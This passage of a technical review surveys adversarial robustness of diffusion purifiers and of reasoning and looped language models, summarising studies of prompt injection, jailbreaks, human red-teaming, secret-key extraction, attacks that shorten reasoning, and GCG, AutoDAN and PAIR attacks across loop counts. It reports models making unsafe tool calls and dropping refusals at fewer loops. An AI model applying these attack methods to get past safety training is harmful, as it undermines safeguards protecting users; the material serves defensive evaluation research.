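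They also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise hides less well. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to at most 3.13%, even with majority voting. The attack limits its changes using a measure of perceived similarity instead of an L∞ norm, so this figure isn't comparable with those at 8/255.

### Does more denoising help?

Li and colleagues kept the noise level at 100 and varied the number of denoising steps. They compared DDPM, a sampler that adds a little fresh noise at each step, with DDIM, which doesn't.

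| Denoising steps | DDPM, attacked | DDIM, attacked | DDPM, clean | DDIM, clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 41.41% | 17.58% | 91.80% |
| 5 | 31.25% | 42.16% | 68.75% | 92.38% |
| 10 | 41.02% | 41.02% | 84.77% | 92.18% |
| 100 | 45.83% | 41.21% | 90.49% | 93.50% |

With DDIM, robustness stays flat from one denoising step to 100. With DDPM, robust accuracy rises with the number of steps, but mostly because clean accuracy rises too. Of the images classified correctly without an attack, the share still classified correctly under attack rises only from 45% at five steps to 51% at 100.

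Lee and Kim found that more denoising steps improved robustness, especially with DDPM. In one of their experiments, however, the attacker always used five steps while the defence used up to the maximum, so the attack matched the defence less closely as the defence added steps. Using fewer steps can weaken an attack considerably. Against a 100-step DiffPure with a smaller classifier, attacks through 20, 10 and 4 steps left accuracy at 46.84%, 50.12% and 62.93%, respectively.

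The amount of noise has a clearer effect. In Lee and Kim's tests, raising the noise level from 100 to 200 increased robust accuracy from 37.15% to 51.29% with DDIM and from 44.77% to 50.43% with DDPM. Robust accuracy fell again above 200, and clean accuracy fell throughout. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers for AI agents that use web pages, likewise attributes robustness on shopping pages to the overall noise level. Estimating the noise level separately for each input added nothing.

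### How to test these defences

Croce and colleagues extended the usual checklist for robustness evaluations, and the diffusion studies have added to it. Their advice comes to this:

- Report the static model's robust accuracy and the inference cost next to the defence's results.
- When transferring attacks from the static model, keep the perturbation with the highest loss even if it failed there.
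- Run Square and RayS on both the defence and the static model. These attacks can expose a defence that only disrupts gradients, but they are weak against random purifiers. Square left DiffPure with 82.81% accuracy in Kang and colleagues' tests, compared with 46.88% under their own attack.
- Backpropagate through the whole loop. If memory runs out, recompute the steps or shorten the loop, and prefer either to the adjoint method.
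- Average over the defence's randomness, and also try a fixed seed. For diffusion purifiers, Lee and Kim recommend PGD with averaging over AutoAttack, which left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy when PGD left 46.84%.
- Purify each final image many times, since one run says little about how often it fails.

Testing purification defences with adaptive attacks takes a lot of computation. Lee and Kim estimate that one experiment with 200 attack steps, 20 noise samples and 30 network calls per purification takes almost ten days on a single A100 graphics processor. Skipping these tests is risky even for simple defences. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, an adaptive attack on 60 shopping pages reduced the accuracy of an agent protected by JPEG compression from 40.0% to 8.3%.

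### The case for continuing

Croce and colleagues called their results disappointing but still consider the approach promising. A defence that adapts to each input can respond in ways that a fixed network cannot, and its extra computation might force the attacker to add even more. So far, the extra computation required of attackers has mostly delayed successful attacks by a year or two.

The best argument for purification is that it isn't tied to one type of attack. Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model, ADBM, specifically to remove adversarial perturbations, and compared it with classifiers adversarially trained on L∞ perturbations:

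| Defence | L∞, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best adversarially trained classifier under L∞ | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The purifiers are much less robust than the classifiers to the attack the classifiers were trained on, but much more robust to the other two. The L∞ gap is probably wider than it looks, because the purifiers' figures don't account for repeated submissions. ADBM also needs little compute for a defence of this kind. With a single denoising step it keeps 45.7% accuracy at 8/255, so nearly all of its robustness comes from one call to the diffusion model.

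The case for using more computation is weaker. Lee and Kim proposed eight rounds of noising and denoising, repeated ten times, which raised robust accuracy from 46.84% to 55.82%. Their defence takes 4,700 denoising steps per image, compared with DiffPure's 100. The strongest attack they found passed through only seven denoising steps, while each run of the defence has 470. Shortening the attacker's loop had a large effect on DiffPure, so some or all of the nine-point gain may come from a weaker attack.

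Purification doesn't combine well with adversarial training. When Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, its robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24% at noise level 100 and to 52.97% at level 200.

Kassis and colleagues suggest giving the purifier private random dynamics that an attacker can't copy, provided that this doesn't just mask the gradients again. Text purifiers have had much less scrutiny. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), no published adaptive attack had yet broken either of the two main diffusion-based ones, DiffuseDef and MaskPure, which was also true of DiffPure in 2022.

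## Language models that loop or reason for longer

A language model can use extra computation to produce its answer, whereas purification uses it to clean an input before classification. A looped (or recurrent-depth) model runs one block of layers several times on its hidden state before it outputs each token, which is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model writes intermediate text before its final answer, and each token of that text requires another pass through the whole network.

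A looped model fits the formula z(t+1) = f(z(t), x) directly. In a reasoning model, the state is the text written so far, and each inference step adds one token. The model has access to the prompt at every step, so it resembles a recall network. But it usually samples tokens at random, and an attacker can't backpropagate through that sampling as they could through a loop.

The number of steps is also harder to control in a reasoning model. Whoever runs a looped model can set the loop count exactly, while users of a reasoning model usually choose an effort level, such as low or high. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) notes that developers implement these levels in different ways and don't always fully disclose how. Qwen3, for example, enforces a limit by interrupting the reasoning, while Inkling was trained to respond to a numerical effort value. Step curves for reasoning models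 therefore often have requested effort or average compute on the horizontal axis.

### Budgets and success when the input is text

Text has no natural equivalent of ε. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and many attackers don't need their prompt to resemble any particular original. Researchers therefore limit the attacker's resources, such as the number of tokens in the prompt, the number of tries or the number of places where the attacker can insert text. These limits are hard to compare. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures three families of attack in a common unit, the number of arithmetic operations, though this ignores practical constraints such as memory and waiting time.

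The number of tries matters a great deal, as it does against purifiers that draw new noise on every run.

An attack's success can be equally hard to define. Anyone can check whether the attack made the model answer "42", but people or other models have to judge whether it produced harmful advice, and their judgments often differ.

### Reasoning compute in o1-preview and o1-mini

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the reasoning compute of o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they tested. In the main experiments, the model received a maths problem and a passage written by the attacker, which it was instructed to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

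| Task and attack | Attacker's budget | Effect of more reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, with many examples of the wrong behaviour | Tokens | Success tends to zero |
| Maths, with another model revising the attack after each failure | Up to 25 tries | Success falls |
| Maths, with optimised vectors in place of words | Number of vectors, their length, or attack steps | Success usually falls |
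| Question answering, with instructions planted in a web page | Number of insertions | Success falls to zero in most settings |
| Harmful requests, with another model revising the attack | Up to 25 tries | Little or no change |

The attack with many examples shows the trend most clearly. It succeeded more often as the number of attack tokens grew, but at any fixed number its success rate tended to zero as reasoning compute increased. When the attacker's goal was to get seven times the correct answer, the success rate first rose with compute and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because a model with very little compute couldn't follow the pattern in the attacker's examples.

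The optimised vectors are the closest equivalent to a white-box gradient attack. Gradients can't pass through sampled tokens, so Zaremba and colleagues recorded the model's chains of reasoning and trained the vectors to make those chains, followed by the attacker's answer, more probable. At test time the model wrote new chains for new problems. Treating the recorded chains as fixed is presumably a worse approximation for longer chains, so the attack may weaken as chains get longer even if the model's robustness doesn't change. When the norm of the vectors was not limited, a few were enough for a success rate near 100%.

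The results for the attacking model may also be misleading. The plots show the defender's compute per attack run, and a run ends at the first success or the 25th try. If that compute is a total over all tries, runs that succeed quickly use little compute and runs that fail repeatedly use a lot. Success would then appear to fall as compute rises, even if longer reasoning did not help the defender.

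### Harmful requests and human testers

The type of attack made a large difference on harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 requests with 35 known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Robustness to this fixed set rose almost steadily with compute. But another model that could rewrite each request after a failure succeeded within a few tries at every compute level.

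Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacking model often removed the harmful intent from a request, so the answer might not have broken any policy even when the judge marked the attack as a success. This explanation is plausible, but they examined the ambiguity of at least some of these tasks after seeing that more compute didn't help. An adaptive attack that is simply stronger than a fixed list would produce the same result. Having people label the ambiguous requests in advance would help separate the two explanations.

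Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five compute levels, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and Zaremba and colleagues then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Compute level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average tries per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

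The lowest level was the easiest to attack. If the tries were independent, the difference in average tries between levels 1 and 5 is about two standard errors, and levels 2 to 4 are indistinguishable. The bottom row probably exaggerates the benefit of compute, because level 1 was tested only on prompts that had worked at higher levels, and level 5 only on prompts that had worked at lower ones. Testing the prompts from each level at every level would remove this bias.

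Attackers can also target the amount of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less, which made it easier to mislead. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview. Operators can detect this attack because unusually short reasoning is easy to flag.

### Open models and exposed reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its limit, they ended the reasoning and asked for the final answer, and if it stopped early, they added a word that prompted it to continue.

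QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions in about 75% of cases with the longest reasoning, up from 35% with the shortest. It protected a secret key in about 80% of cases, up from 60%. Wu and colleagues explain that their prompts told the models how to handle such attacks, and that longer reasoning gave the models more chances to apply those instructions. Reasoning length made little difference on plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning limit.

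These figures count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for unsafe content, robustness instead fell as the models reasoned for longer. Against planted instructions, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Robustness on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40% across the models.

Some decline follows from the way this measure works, because adding text to a chain can't remove a secret that it already contains. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something unsafe, the chance of a leak within L tokens is at least

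1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

With p = 0.0001, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The formula assumes a constant risk per token, which real chains may not have, but it shows how a tiny risk can add up.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a secret key succeeds as soon as it appears in visible reasoning. Someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to change the final output, so they gain little if the model follows the instruction only in its reasoning. They can gain more if the model can use tools while it reasons. With simulated tools, the share of cases in which Phi-4-reasoning made an unsafe call rose from 0% to about 13% as its token limit rose from 100 to 8,000.

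Hiding the reasoning gives only partial protection. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Does extra compute help robust models most?

Reasoning helped much less against altered images. In the o1 study, a version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of the pictures in Attack-Bard, and 39% with the most reasoning. Attack-Bard contains 200 images with L∞ perturbations of up to 16/255, optimised on other models.

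In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that extra compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model that can't recognise what is in a picture has little to reason about. In one example, a model looked for a weevil's snout, concluded that there wasn't one and gave the wrong answer. With an adversarially trained image encoder, the same model mentioned the snout 28 times and answered correctly.

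The experiment compared short answers with answers given after reasoning, using both Attack-Bard and the original images. LLaVA has no adversarial training, FARE has a little and Delta2 has a lot. The two larger models had to choose from 1,000 labels instead of 30.

| Model | Clean, short answer | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, short answer | Attacked, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
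| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

On attacked images, reasoning brought a statistically significant gain only for FARE and Delta2, as McDonald and colleagues predicted. But it hardly reduced the attack's damage. The gap between clean and attacked accuracy stayed at 5.5 points for FARE and about zero for Delta2, and it grew for the other three models. The attack had no measurable effect on Delta2, so reasoning brought only its usual benefit there. The evidence that robust models gain more is also weaker than the significance tests suggest. LLaVA gained 6.5 points and FARE 9.5, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 images.

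McDonald and colleagues also ran white-box PGD attacks, in which they added computation by repeating, up to five times, a sentence that contradicted the attacker's goal. At a budget of 64/255, this raised the average number of steps the attack needed to succeed from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA. At 16/255, the average for FARE rose from 18.8 to 27.2. These results fit the hypothesis, but a longer prompt isn't the same as longer reasoning, and an attack that takes more steps may still succeed.

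### Chosen length and observed length

Several studies have associated failures with longer reasoning, which seems to contradict the o1 results. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports that models were more vulnerable to attack in thinking mode and that harmful answers followed longer reasoning. In *D-REX* (2025), models that reasoned for longer also had higher jailbreak rates, but the trend was not consistent within individual models. Zaremba and colleagues found that, at all but the lowest compute setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on typical cases.

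How long a model reasons in a given case is a poor guide to how reasoning affects robustness, because a difficult attack may cause both long reasoning and failure. Differences in training also confound comparisons between models. A better test changes the setting that controls reasoning length while keeping the model and prompts the same.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models, at low, medium and high reasoning effort on requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines several pieces of text. In the shortest contexts, the share of safe responses rose from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium, but only 92% at high.

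Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, pressured nine frontier reasoning models over several turns of conversation. Most resisted better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. A defence based on the model's confidence failed because long reasoning had made the models overconfident.

### Random noise in looped models

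Olszowiec and colleagues measured how looped models respond to noise in their hidden state. They added the noise once, before the first loop, and only at the last token of the prompt. Ouro and LoopUS receive the prompt once and carry it forward in the hidden state from loop to loop. Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo start from a random state and receive the prompt again at every loop.

Ouro's answers survived noise as large as the state. At twice that size, the models that carry the prompt still wrote fluent text but often misread the request. Ouro-1.4B's refusal rate on safety-related requests fell from 73% to 25%, but only 12 of the 73 answers that changed followed a harmful request. At four times the state's size, these models produced text that was broken or unrelated to the prompt.

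Even noise 50 times the size of the state had little effect on the models that re-read the prompt. Their wording changed, but they gave about as many fluent answers and refusals as before. These models were trained to start from random states, so a fairer test would add noise to the embedded prompt that they read at each loop.

Both results measure robustness to random noise, which rarely points in a harmful direction, so they don't measure adversarial robustness. A random vector of length r in d dimensions typically moves the state by only about r/√d along any particular direction. Ouro's state has 2,048 dimensions, so noise four times the length of the state moves it by about 9% of its length in the direction an attacker would choose. An attacker who knew that direction could move the state equally far with a perturbation about 45 times smaller. A real attacker would also have to produce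 this movement by changing the prompt, which adding random noise to the state doesn't test.

Li and colleagues also used random noise to test the partial updates in *Rectified Looped Transformer*. Noise in the initial embedding moved the final state less than in an ordinary looped model. However, they measured absolute distances before normalisation, and the two models' states differed in how much their size changed. Between the first and eighth loops, the ordinary model's state grew to about five times its size, while the state in their design shrank to 0.65 times its size. Some of the difference in distance may therefore be due only to the size of the states.

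### Attacks across loop counts

*Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* tested optimised attacks on two sizes of Ouro. GCG uses gradients to search for text to add to a prompt, AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the prompt. The table gives success rates averaged over four benchmarks and loop counts from one to four. The last column counts an attack as successful if any of its four versions, each built for a different loop count, succeeds.

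| Model and attack | Built for the tested loop count | Built for another loop count | Any of the four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro-1.4B, GCG | 74.14% | 54.58% | 89.97% |
| Ouro-1.4B, AutoDAN | 49.60% | 43.77% | 74.10% |
| Ouro-1.4B, PAIR | 61.21% | 41.74% | 74.90% |
| Ouro-2.6B, GCG | 81.82% | 73.99% | 94.82% |
| Ouro-2.6B, AutoDAN | 51.62% | 51.49% | 81.26% |
| Ouro-2.6B, PAIR | 85.65% | 64.12% | 97.65% |

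Without an attack, the models gave harmful answers to about 30% of the requests. Attacks usually worked best at the loop count they were built for, but many worked at other loop counts too. The last column also shows how many successful prompts a single search missed. Combining the four versions added 12 to 30 points, but it would have added nothing if the search at the tested loop count had found every prompt that works there. Some of the gain may come from having four tries.

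Running more loops did not reliably protect models against these attacks. Plain harmful requests succeeded less often as the loop count rose, but the attack success rate could increase. For Ouro-2.6B, attacks succeeded most often at three loops, so testing only the final loop would have missed the depth at which the model was most vulnerable. More generally, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, found that safety-trained behaviour at full depth does not necessarily hold when the model runs fewer loops.

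*Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* also proposes a defence, SafeBridge, which trains the model for safety at several loop counts at once. It reduced average attack success from 50.44% to 4.56% on Ouro-1.4B and from 65.66% to 9.85% on Ouro-2.6B. But the paper reports 48 sets of attacks per model size, not per trained version, which suggests that the researchers built the attacks once and reused them on the defended models. If so, the low figures measure resistance to transferred attacks, and new attacks built against the defended models could succeed much more often.

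### Running past the trained number of loops

Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro, which was trained with four loops, for six. The base versions predicted the next token of a prompt best at the third or fourth loop and then got worse. On maths prompts, the accuracy of Ouro-1.4B fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. The versions with extra reasoning training were usually best after one or two loops. In the 1.4B version of these, the later loops corrected 7.0% of predictions and changed 9.1% from right to wrong. Huginn improved from 45.4% to 62.0% over 16 loops without declining, but it was trained with an average of 32.

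Li and colleagues trained an ordinary looped model with eight loops, and it averaged 38.05% on ten benchmarks when run for 32 loops. Their version with partial updates averaged 42.88% at 32 loops, close to its 43.53% at eight.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, found that harmful answers to plain requests became rarer as the loop count rose from one to eight, twice the trained number, although next-token accuracy was already falling at six. A model that is losing the ability to answer may also give fewer harmful answers, so safety results past the trained loop count should be reported alongside ordinary accuracy at the same loop counts.
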